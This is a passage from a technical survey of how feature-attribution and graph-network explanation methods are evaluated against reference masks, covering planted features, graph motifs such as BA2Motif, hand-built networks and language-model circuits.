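In natural pictures, the argument from accuracy usually fails because the original content also predicts the label. This problem affected a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who used pictures of dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Since their network did well on the background alone, they took the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues checked a network trained on the same data and found high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so a mask of only the background was not justified. They make a similar objection to the 2019 benchmark BAM, in which Yang and Kim expect a network that classifies backgrounds to give relevance to a foreground object correlated with the label. The network could rely on the background and ignore the object.

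Their remedy, the coin toss, is a special case of a general procedure in which each label keeps its value with probability *r* and flips otherwise. This limits the expected accuracy of any model that ignores the planted feature to the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. The limit is 80 percent at *r* = 0.8 and 50 percent at *r* = 0.5. A model could exceed the limit by luck, but not by much. With a limit of 50 percent and 200 test pictures, the chance of reaching 95 percent is below one in 10⁴³.

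Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of eight bird species in four easily confused pairs. They set *r* to 0.5 and altered part of each positive picture by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95 percent accuracy. They measured relevance mass in the region that the alteration can affect, including in unaltered pictures, because the absence of an alteration is also evidence. Of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent against 40 percent for a random map, but none came consistently close to 100 percent. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. As accuracy improved during training, the region's share of relevance rose steadily only for SHAP on watermarks.

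Of the designs in this section that use trained models and natural data without restricting what the model can read, this one gives the best evidence that the model used the planted feature, but it doesn't show that the model used nothing else. A brightened patch is easiest to recognise by comparing it with the rest of the picture, so a network may also need suppressors, which here are pixels outside the region that cannot predict a random label by themselves. The questions in CLEVR-XAI have the same weakness, since deciding which sphere is "tiny" may involve looking at its neighbours. An opaque watermark largely avoids this problem because it looks the same on any picture, so the low scores for watermarks are the clearest failures of the explanation methods.

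Text allows even tighter control. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, classified more than 97 percent of the reviews correctly. It could only have done so by using the articles, but they received 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3 percent across 11 training runs. One likely reason is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before applying attention, so a high weight on "beer" may carry information from the "the" in front of it.

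Rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those alone, did much better, selecting almost exactly the articles in nearly all settings. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder. They made the articles in one half of each review depend on the label and set each of those in the other half to a randomly chosen word. The models still selected almost only articles, but one type, trained by reinforcement learning, missed some of the informative ones and selected uninformative ones instead. Its accuracy remained above 97 percent because a single informative article reveals the label.

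## Experiments with relevant subgraphs planted in graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. To test explanations of graph neural networks, researchers usually plant a motif, a small subgraph that determines the label, and use its edges as the reference mask. As with features planted in images and tables, high accuracy shows that the network used something about the motif, but not which part or property. The problem is worse in graphs because adding a motif also changes simple statistics of the whole graph, such as the number of edges.

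### The standard test

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), the 2019 GNNExplainer paper introduced this kind of test, and later work used the same datasets or close variants. The experimenter generates a random base graph and attaches a motif, typically a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof). The base is often a Barabási–Albert graph, which grows one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

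In one common dataset, BA2Motif, half the graphs contain a house and the other half a ring of five nodes, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart. Every node starts with the same features. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' features, combines the sum with its own and transforms the result. After three layers, its features depend on nodes up to three steps away. The network then adds up the features of all the nodes and classifies the total. In other datasets, such as BA-Shapes, the network classifies single nodes by whether they belong to a house.

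An explanation method scores each edge, and the experimenter computes the AUROC of these scores with the motif's edges as positives. A BA2Motif graph with a house motif has 26 edges, six of them in the house, so there are 6 × 20 = 120 pairs of a house edge and a non-house edge to compare.

In larger graphs, edges far from the motif can raise AUROC, just as background pixels can in a photograph. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in evaluation metrics, synthetic data generation, and the presentation of explanations.

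### When the motif is the wrong mask

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer identify several situations in which comparing scores with a motif gives a misleading result. Chaszczewicz groups them into four pitfalls.

A network may treat one class as the default. Suppose it computes 2h − 1, where *h* is 1 if it detects a house and 0 otherwise, and predicts "ring" when the result is negative. For a graph with a ring, the output of −1 comes entirely from the constant, so a faithful explanation assigns zero to every edge, including those in the ring, and gets an AUROC of 0.5. Even if the explanations of house graphs were perfect, the average AUROC over two equally common classes would be 0.75.

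A network may also need only part of the motif. A ring of five nodes contains no triangle, so a network can recognise a house by its triangular roof. If it uses only the triangle's three edges, and an explanation scores those edges 1 and all other edges 0, the three edges score higher than the edges outside the motif in all 60 of their pairs. The other three motif edges tie in all 60 of theirs. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (60 + 30)/120, again 0.75, and IoU is 0.5.

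A trivial rule may find the motif without examining the network. For example, if a house joins the base graph at a bottom corner, a rule could rank edges by how close they are to the node at the top of the house. The two roof edges come first, then the top and sides of the square. The bottom edge ties with the edge that joins the house to the base graph. With 20 edges outside the house, this rule gets an AUROC of 0.996. An explanation method that only favoured nearby edges would therefore appear excellent. As Chaszczewicz reports, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by how easily a random walk reaches them, almost always beat the more sophisticated methods on the original datasets.

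Finally, the network may be weak or ill suited to the task. If it is right only 60 percent of the time on two equally common classes, the explanation may match the motif poorly because the network did not learn the rule. The network's design also matters. A network with one layer uses information only from a node and its direct neighbours, so it cannot detect a ring of five nodes. Other designs have to process nodes outside the motif, so a faithful explanation will include some of them.

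Faber and colleagues still preferred planted motifs to deletion tests. If either of two motifs is enough for a label and a graph contains both, removing one leaves the output unchanged, as with the redundant features discussed earlier. Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid the pitfalls. According to Chaszczewicz, the methods designed for graphs did badly on them, gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

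### A second rule that fits the labels

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that three common datasets have a problem that affects the whole mask. They used four datasets of graphs in two classes:

- BA2Motif: a house or a ring of five nodes.
- BA2grid: a three-by-three grid or no motif.
- GridHouse: both a grid and a house, or only one of them.
- HouseColors: at least one green house or at least one blue house.

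They trained three kinds of network on each. Two, GIN (graph isomorphism network) and GraphConv, stack separately trained layers. The third, GESN (graph echo state network), applies one layer repeatedly until the node values settle. Its internal weights are random and fixed, and only its final classifier is trained. The best model of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

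Yet in three of the datasets, a classifier that knows only the average number of edges per node (the average degree) can also reach 100 percent:

| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

The average node degrees in BA2Motif follow from the edge counts. A five-node ring has five edges and a house has six. Every graph has 25 nodes, and those with a ring have 25 edges while those with a house have 26. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degrees are 50/25 = 2 and 52/25 = 2.08. A network can therefore separate the classes by counting edges, without recognising either shape.

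Fontanesi and colleagues therefore made a second mask of the high-degree nodes, which push the average up towards class 1. They explained the networks with integrated gradients and class activation maps (CAM), scoring nodes instead of edges, and computed AUROC against each mask:

| Dataset | Network | Integrated gradients: motif | Integrated gradients: high degree | CAM: motif | CAM: high degree |
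|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| | GraphConv | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.863 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| | GraphConv | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.000 |
| | GIN | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
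| | GraphConv | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.900 |

For GESN on BA2Motif, CAM scores only 0.769 against the motif but perfectly against the high-degree nodes. For GIN on the same data, the score for integrated gradients falls from 1.000 to 0.412, which is worse than chance. On HouseColors, where average degree does not help with prediction, both methods score at least 0.947 against the motif for all three networks.

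Which method appears better depends on the mask. In all six comparisons on GIN and GraphConv, the ranking of integrated gradients and CAM reverses when the mask is the high-degree nodes instead of the motif. With GESN, the methods tie against the high-degree nodes on two datasets, and their ranking reverses on the third. A benchmark that used only the motif could therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order, and 100 percent accuracy would not have revealed the error.

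Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule, while GIN and GraphConv relied on the motifs. The conclusion about GESN is convincing because two different explanation methods highlight the same nodes. The conclusion about the other networks is partly circular because it uses explanations to determine what the networks do, and the explanation methods disagree. On BA2grid, CAM suggests that GIN used the motif, while integrated gradients match the high-degree nodes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients favour high-degree nodes when the input features carry no information. If so, the perfect match reflects a bias of the method rather than what GIN learned.

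A more direct test would be to run the network on graphs for which the two rules give different answers, such as a ring graph with an extra edge elsewhere. Its average degree would be 2.08, as in the house class, but it would contain no house.

Fontanesi and colleagues also tested GNNExplainer, but dropped it after the comparison with the motifs because most of its scores were close to those of random explanations. They did not report how well it matched the high-degree nodes. GNNExplainer's lowest score was 0.367, for GESN on BA2Motif, but the motif was probably the wrong mask for that network.

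### The right mask can depend on the number of layers

In a follow-up, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), Fontanesi and colleagues varied the number of layers. They kept models with an average cross-validation accuracy above 90 percent and explained them with CAM. A graph's class score in these networks is a weighted sum over its nodes, and CAM gives each node its own term in the sum. These are the average AUROCs on BA2Motif:

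| Network | Mask | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | high degree | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GraphConv | motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | high degree | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PNA | motif | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| | high degree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

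GIN changes from the degree pattern to the motif pattern at two layers and GraphConv at three. PNA (principal neighbourhood aggregation) and GESN always follow degree, which PNA uses directly in its calculation by design. The other two datasets show the same changes.

The one-layer results hold whether or not CAM is reliable. If every node starts with the same features, summing the features of a node's neighbours once gives only the number of neighbours. A one-layer network that separates the classes must therefore use degree, so the motif mask is the wrong ground truth for it. A network with more layers can use either degree or the motif, and its accuracy doesn't show which it uses.

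The choice of mask can even vary between training runs of the same design on the same data. Among two-layer GIN models on BA2Motif, those with small weights matched the high-degree nodes better, while those with large weights matched the motif better.

### Generated graphs with more varied structure

Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, a graph generator that aims to avoid the pitfalls identified by Faber and colleagues. It starts with many copies of a motif, grows a small random graph around each and connects these graphs. The task is to tell whether a node's direct neighbours belong to one motif or two. ShapeGGen produces masks for nodes, edges and node features, and users can vary the motif, the size of the graph and how strongly the features predict the label.

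The main dataset has 13,150 nodes and house motifs. Agarwal and colleagues trained a three-layer GIN, kept the top 25 percent of each explanation and measured GEA, the best IoU with any valid mask. They also gave the network only the selected parts and measured how far its output moved, a score they call unfaithfulness. SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected subgraph, had the highest GEA:

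| Method | Nodes: GEA | Nodes: unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Edges: GEA | Edges: unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | – | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| Random scores | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.135 | 0.419 |

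On nodes, SubgraphX is best by both measures, but GNNExplainer and integrated gradients match the mask less well than random scores do. On edges, the two measures conflict. SubgraphX has the highest GEA and the worst unfaithfulness, while PGExplainer, which trains a second network to predict the important edges, has the lowest GEA and the best unfaithfulness. Either the network relied on edges outside the mask, or cutting the graph down to a quarter of its edges produced inputs too unfamiliar for unfaithfulness to be a reliable measure, but the results do not show which.

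The node mask may not match what the network relied on. Four of the 11 node features in this dataset also predict the label, so the network may predict it partly from those features instead of the graph's structure. ShapeGGen marks these features in a separate mask, but that doesn't show how much the network relied on each source. The node mask also covers motifs up to three steps away, because a three-layer network can use information from that distance, although the label depends only on motifs that include a direct neighbour. If a network had learned this rule exactly, a faithful explanation would leave out the more distant motifs and score lower as a result.

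Better data have not produced a stable ranking of explanation methods either. Chaszczewicz describes more synthetic graphs, which Longa and colleagues built largely as Faber and colleagues had recommended. The best method varied by dataset, and some methods worked well on certain network designs but failed on others. This could be because different networks solve the same task in different ways, or because the explanation methods have weaknesses.

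### Retraining without the marked edges

Another response is to check the mask itself. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, remove the highest-ranked fraction *t* of edges from every training and test graph, train the network further on the reduced graphs and measure its accuracy on new ones:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction *t*

A high value means the removed edges carried information the network could not replace. The extra training serves the same purpose as in remove-and-retrain.

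To check a dataset's mask, Amara and colleagues compared three orders for removing edges: marked edges first, marked edges last, and random. They validated the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains a house or a grid. Removing marked edges first caused a sharp drop in accuracy after 10 percent of the edges were gone, but removing them last did not. Without the extra training, accuracy fell even when unmarked edges were removed first, so that drop came from the graphs being unfamiliar to the model.

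This is good evidence that the marked edges contain the information needed for the label, but it does not show how the network uses them. Marked edges make up about 6.5 percent of a BA-HouseGrid graph on average, so removing 10 percent of edges usually deletes the whole motif. In BA2Motif, doing so would also remove the difference in average degree. Accuracy would then fall under either of the rules that Fontanesi and colleagues found, recognising a house or counting edges, so the test could not distinguish between them.

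The procedure is also a weak basis for ranking explanation methods. On all but one of the datasets with masks, removing edges at random did about as much damage as removing the marked ones. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations among informative edges, since losing a few can destroy the pattern. A simple calculation supports this explanation, since removing five of the 26 edges in a BA2Motif house graph at random leaves all six house edges intact only 24 percent of the time.

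Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion did worse than random removal on most datasets, while GNNExplainer was competitive with both random removal and the true mask. Amara and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods are uninformative, contrary to earlier comparisons. However, random removal damages motifs everywhere, while a method that consistently highlights the same part of a motif may leave enough of the rest for the retrained network to tell the classes apart. For example, if every house loses its roof, the remaining open square still differs from a ring. Such a method could describe the original network correctly and still get a low GInX score.

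### Nodes with only one valid path

An experimenter can also restrict the test to cases in which the mask is unambiguous. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) does this with the infection task from Faber and colleagues. Its random graphs each have 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. For each node, a four-layer network predicts the length of the shortest directed path from an infected node, with all lengths of five or more grouped into one class. The network made no mistakes on the test graph.

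The mask is the shortest path from an infected node. If a node has two shortest paths, the network could use either, so He, Mishne and colleagues keep only nodes with a single shortest path. They also leave out nodes five or more steps away, because these have no path to mark and the network may predict "five or more" by default. On the remaining nodes, their method of tracing the most relevant path recovered 99.07 percent of the true paths exactly, compared with 91.12 percent for an earlier approximation.

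The network's design strengthens this test because information can travel at most four steps through its four layers. If the nearest infected node is four steps away and only one path leads from it, the signal can arrive only along that path. At shorter distances, the signal could also arrive by a longer path, so the argument is weaker.

Even when a node has only one shortest path to an infected node, that path is not all the evidence. To answer "three", the network must also establish that no infected node is one or two steps away, which depends on other edges. An AUROC over all edges would penalise an explanation for including those edges. Evaluating only the strongest path avoids this problem. The result doesn't cover nodes with several equally short paths, because the evaluation excludes them.

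A simpler task in the same study shows how the treatment of evidence against a label affects the mask. Most nodes are grey, a few are red or blue, and the network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. A one-layer linear network can solve this by adding a fixed amount for each red neighbour and subtracting the same amount for each blue one. For a node labelled "red", edges to red neighbours count for the label, edges to blue neighbours count against it, and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant. Edge gradients, which measure how the output changes with the weight of each edge, reproduce all three groups.

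GNNExplainer gives both the blue and the grey edges a score of zero. He, Mishne and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it keeps edges with positive gradients and discards those with negative ones, regardless of the size of the gradients. In this experiment, its scores had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a mask of the positive gradients. When they used GNNExplainer to explain "blue" instead, it found the edges that counted against "red".

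If a node has three red neighbours, one blue and six grey, GNNExplainer gets an AUROC of 1 against a mask of the red edges. Against a mask of the red and blue edges, its AUROC falls to 21/24, or 0.88, because the blue edge ties with the six grey ones. The explanation is the same in both cases, but only the first mask matches what GNNExplainer is designed to find. The theory may not extend to tests such as BA2Motif, because when He, Mishne and colleagues classified whole graphs, the gradient for nearly every edge changed sign as that edge's weight varied.

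### Explanations that only signal the answer

Some graph networks produce their own explanations. An extractor selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that this design does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier uses only the selected part.

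Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the label is whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself, then pass on only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The classifier then only needs to learn that violet means "more blue" and green means "not more blue". The network always predicts the correct label, but its explanation consists of a node that had no influence on the count. The two colours could also swap roles without affecting accuracy.

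The theorem covers five published designs. It shows that such solutions can achieve the best possible accuracy, but it does not show that training will find them. To test this, Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs in the usual way but chose settings that favoured small explanations. Two highlighted green and violet nodes while classifying at least 98 percent of the coloured graphs correctly.

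On handwritten digits converted to graphs, the results depended on the design:

| Design | Accuracy | AUROC against the digit | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 94.7% | 0.825 | 2.4% |
| SMGNN | 86.8% | 0.432 | 99.5% |

SMGNN highlighted background pixels. In this case, the low AUROC correctly indicated a bad explanation, but a faithful explanation of a network that really used the background would also have scored low. Azzolin and colleagues introduce the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to distinguish these cases, and the last column gives its results. EST keeps the highlighted nodes, adds back various parts of the graph and checks whether the prediction changes. If the violet node were the real reason for "more blue", adding only red nodes to it would not change the prediction. In the example above, adding them makes the network pass on the green node and change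 its answer.

Older faithfulness tests often missed irrelevant explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give such explanations, and on the coloured graphs some existing tests rejected none of those from one network design. EST rejected about half of them when it tried up to 50 altered graphs per explanation, and more when it could try more. However, it can reject a faithful explanation if the altered graph is unlike those the network was trained on, and it does not detect irrelevant nodes added to an otherwise complete explanation.

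A good match with a mask can be equally misleading. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to output explanations that closely matched the features people had marked but omitted other attributes the networks relied on. This requires control over training, so it doesn't apply directly to methods that explain a finished network, such as integrated gradients. But a company that trains a self-explaining network could hide the network's reliance on a protected attribute this way and still score well against the reference mask.

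## Tests on models whose workings are known

Planting a feature or motif in the data leaves some doubt about what the network uses. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by setting the model's weights themselves, or by training it under constraints that fix how it computes its answer. The reference mask then describes the model as well as the data, so a mismatch between the explanation and the mask counts against the explanation method. This holds only if "using a feature" has one agreed meaning for that model, which it may not have even when the model is very simple.

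### Coefficients and hand-built units

In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the positive class are a weighted sum of the features, and anyone can read the weights. OpenXAI, a toolkit released in 2022, trains such models on real tabular data and uses their coefficients as reference scores. It checks whether an explanation has the same top features as the coefficients, in the same order and with the same signs.

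A feature's coefficient shows how the output responds to a change in that feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed to a particular output. A reference ranking based on either quantity favours the methods that measure it. Suppose the log-odds are 2x₁ − x₂, and a person has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −3. The coefficients are 2 and −1, so the first feature ranks higher, but it adds only 0.2 to this person's log-odds, while the second adds 3. The gradient equals the coefficients. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, measured from zero, give 0.2 and 3, so they disagree with the coefficients on the order and on the second feature's sign. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object on these grounds to an earlier benchmark that used gradients as its reference.

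In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network has one kind of behaviour. The simplest network returns a weighted sum. In another, a categorical feature changes the weight of a continuous one, just as age group might change how much salary matters to a credit score. In a third, a categorical feature cancels a continuous one, just as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. They compute reference scores by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero, and evaluate explanations by their mean squared error against those scores.

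Gradient-based methods have trouble when one feature cancels another. A simplified example is f = max(0, x − 10c), where c = 1 cancels x. The output is 0 along the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0. The Shapley calculation also includes the output for x without c, which is 1, so x gets a score of 0.5 and c gets −0.5. In the hand-built network, Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input.

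Another unit exposed a software fault. Some of its features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no relevance. Six of the seven methods had an error of zero, but DeepLIFT's was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong layer. Moving the step to the right layer reduced the error to zero. On ordinarily trained networks, the faulty version's error was 0.002, among the lowest, so testing only on such networks would not have revealed the fault.

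### Measuring the reference by intervention

A researcher can also leave the model's weights alone and measure how its output responds to controlled changes in the input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this by occlusion, removing or altering one part of the input at a time and using the drop in the output as that part's reference score. They use artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings, and include birds with missing parts in the training images so that the altered inputs are similar to the training data. For time series, they remove the part from the picture, trace the outline of the resulting bird, and record the outline's distance from the centre at each point. The reference remains meaningful even for a poor classifier, such as their time-series model with an F1 of only 0.63, because the measured changes still describe what the model does.

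The test for tables restricts each feature to 101 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and lowers it by one step. The altered row is always a valid input, but the reference is almost the same as the gradient, since a step of 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope. As expected, the gradient came first, with a similarity of 0.98 to the reference. The next best method, LORE, which learns rules from generated neighbours of the input, had 0.78, and integrated gradients had 0.64.

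A single step can also miss what decides the class. The labels in this task are positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

If all three features are 1, the sum is 0.875. Lowering x₁ by one step barely changes the sum, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers it to 0.375 and reverses the label. A network that has learned this rule would depend heavily on x₁, yet the one-step reference would be close to zero. The gradient's top ranking is therefore weak evidence that it is the best method for tables in general. As with any occlusion, duplicate features also get zero when either one is enough for the prediction.

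### Networks that detect groups of atoms

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) combines hand-set weights with real data. It presents 14 graph neural networks, each detecting one motif in a molecule. Every atom except hydrogen is a node, described by its element and its number of attached hydrogens, and every bond is an edge labelled with the bond's type. The motifs come from a published list of 4,860 chemical substructures. About two-thirds of these contain rings, which networks of this kind cannot detect in general, so the 14 motifs are all ring-free.

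Each network works like a logic circuit. A message along a bond is the product of three terms, one each for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond, so it is zero unless all three fit. In the network for Pattern 12, one unit switches on at a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. A second switches on at a carbon with one hydrogen and a single bond to any other atom. The motif is present if both units are on at the same carbon. Networks for larger motifs use up to seven layers to combine small pieces into bigger ones.

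Matuszek and colleagues checked each network on molecules from the PubChem database, including more than five million without the motif, many of them chosen because they resemble it. The networks made no mistakes. The mask marks every atom in every copy of the motif, including neighbouring atoms that only have to be present.

Each network has two versions of its final step. The maximum readout takes the largest value at any node. The bounded readout gives exactly 1 if some node has all the required units switched on, and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over the 14 motifs, for molecules that contain the motif:

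| Method | AUROC, maximum | AUROC, bounded | Average precision, maximum | Average precision, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
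| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| Same score for every atom | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did well only on Pattern 12. On the other 13 motifs, both had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 and an average precision equal to the share of marked atoms. A map that gives every atom the same score produces these values, so the two methods were returning uniform maps rather than ranking the atoms wrongly.

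PGExplainer fails largely because its inputs can be identical for motif edges and irrelevant ones. The network it trains scores each edge from the final-layer values of the two atoms that the edge joins. In these models, most atoms have final values of zero, including many in the motif, because the answer has collected at one atom by then. A motif edge and an irrelevant edge that both join two such atoms therefore get the same score, however the network is trained. Training was also unstable. On Pattern 14, one of the simplest patterns, the best settings from a search worked in only one of seven runs.

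Even PGExplainer's success on Pattern 12 depended on a shortcut. A carbon that satisfies the first condition nearly always satisfies the second, and PGExplainer learned to check only the first. It therefore highlighted formyl anions, rare fragments that lack the single bond. When Matuszek and colleagues rebuilt the Pattern 12 network so that one final unit signalled the whole motif, PGExplainer's AUROC was 1 on every molecule. When they instead moved the final signal to neighbouring atoms, PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly in only 5 percent of molecules.

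The cause of GNNExplainer's failure is less clear. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule with Pattern 14, and none worked. Replacing the products with a minimum, to make the model's response less abrupt, did not help either. One plausible cause is that GNNExplainer begins with every edge partly switched off, which may keep units that count neighbours below their thresholds. The output would then be zero and small changes to the edge weights would not affect it, so the method would have nothing to learn from.

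The results of gradient methods can depend heavily on the model's readout. With the bounded readout, the output is at its ceiling of 1 when the motif is present, so tiny changes to the input have no effect and every gradient is zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an empty input. With the maximum readout, gradients pass through only one copy of the motif when a molecule has several. The mask marks every copy although one is enough for the answer, so the lower AUROC partly reflects the choice of mask, as with duplicate columns in a table.

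With the bounded readout, integrated gradients ranked atoms perfectly on every molecule tested for 11 of the 14 motifs. On about 15 percent of molecules with Pattern 4, however, it ranked an outside atom above part of the motif. In some of these molecules, a nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, one outside the motif. When every input is scaled by α, a unit that detects such nitrogens has the value max(0, 4α³ − 3), which is zero until α reaches about 0.91. Just above that point, a slightly stronger signal from any of the four carbons raises the unit's value and eventually the output. Integrated gradients adds up these effects along the path, so the outside carbon gets credit even though removing it from the complete molecule leaves the prediction unchanged.

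Based on this diagnosis, Matuszek and colleagues built a version of the Pattern 12 network with extra layers that only pass signals along. It gave the same predictions as the original on a million molecules. Integrated gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the original network, but did so in only 7.6 percent of them with the new one, even though the average AUROC was still 0.97. Averages can also hide frequent small errors in the main results. For Pattern 3, Shapley value sampling had an average AUROC of 0.964 but ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules, though drawing more samples improved the result.

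They also tested molecules without the motif, where no atom should stand out in a good explanation. Every method tested this way passed, except for one PGExplainer failure in 140,000 molecules. Blank maps pass automatically, so this result is not evidence for the methods that produced them.

### Edges inside a language model

The same kind of test can apply to a model's internal parts. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and look for the circuit of nodes and edges that performs it. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An edge carries the output of one node to a later one.

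To score an edge, a researcher runs the model on the original text and on an altered one, for example one in which Mary gives the apple. In activation patching, the researcher replaces what the edge carries in the first run with what it carried in the second, and records how far the model's output shifts from "Mary" toward "John". Exact patching takes a separate run for each edge, and even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has about 32,000 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each sending node's output by the gradient at the receiving node. Once every edge has a score, the researcher can compute AUROC as for input features, with the circuit's edges as the positives.

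ACDC, published in 2023, automated the search. It works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Its developers compared the results with circuits other researchers had traced by hand. On the task of predicting a later year than the one in the text, it kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's edges, all of them in the hand-traced circuit.

Hand-traced circuits are a questionable reference because networks contain backups. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads. A few of them, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When researchers disabled these, other heads took over much of this copying, and the published circuit includes eight of these backup heads. In the intact model, replacing a backup head's output changes little, so ACDC would tend to remove a backup head if it tested that head while the name movers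 were still working.

Whether that is an error depends on what "the circuit" means. Suppose a method ranks the circuit's 18 non-backup heads highest and gives the other 126 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads a score of zero. Its AUROC is (18 + 8/2)/26, or 0.85, against the full list of 26 heads, and 1 against a list that leaves out the backups. The full list suits someone who wants to disable the behaviour, while the shorter one describes what happens on an ordinary run. A list of edges requires further judgement, because hand-drawn diagrams often connect groups of heads without specifying the individual connections.

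Attention heads that make the right answer less likely cause a similar problem. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that some researchers want only the components that help with a task, while others want every component with a strong effect. Their benchmark for circuit-finding methods, *MIB*, therefore uses a separate metric for each aim.

### Compiled and retrained transformers

Researchers can avoid these disputes by writing the circuit themselves. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles short programs into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes its circuit as an MLP in the first layer that marks each "x" and an attention head in the second that combines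 the marks. The program determines the reference edges.

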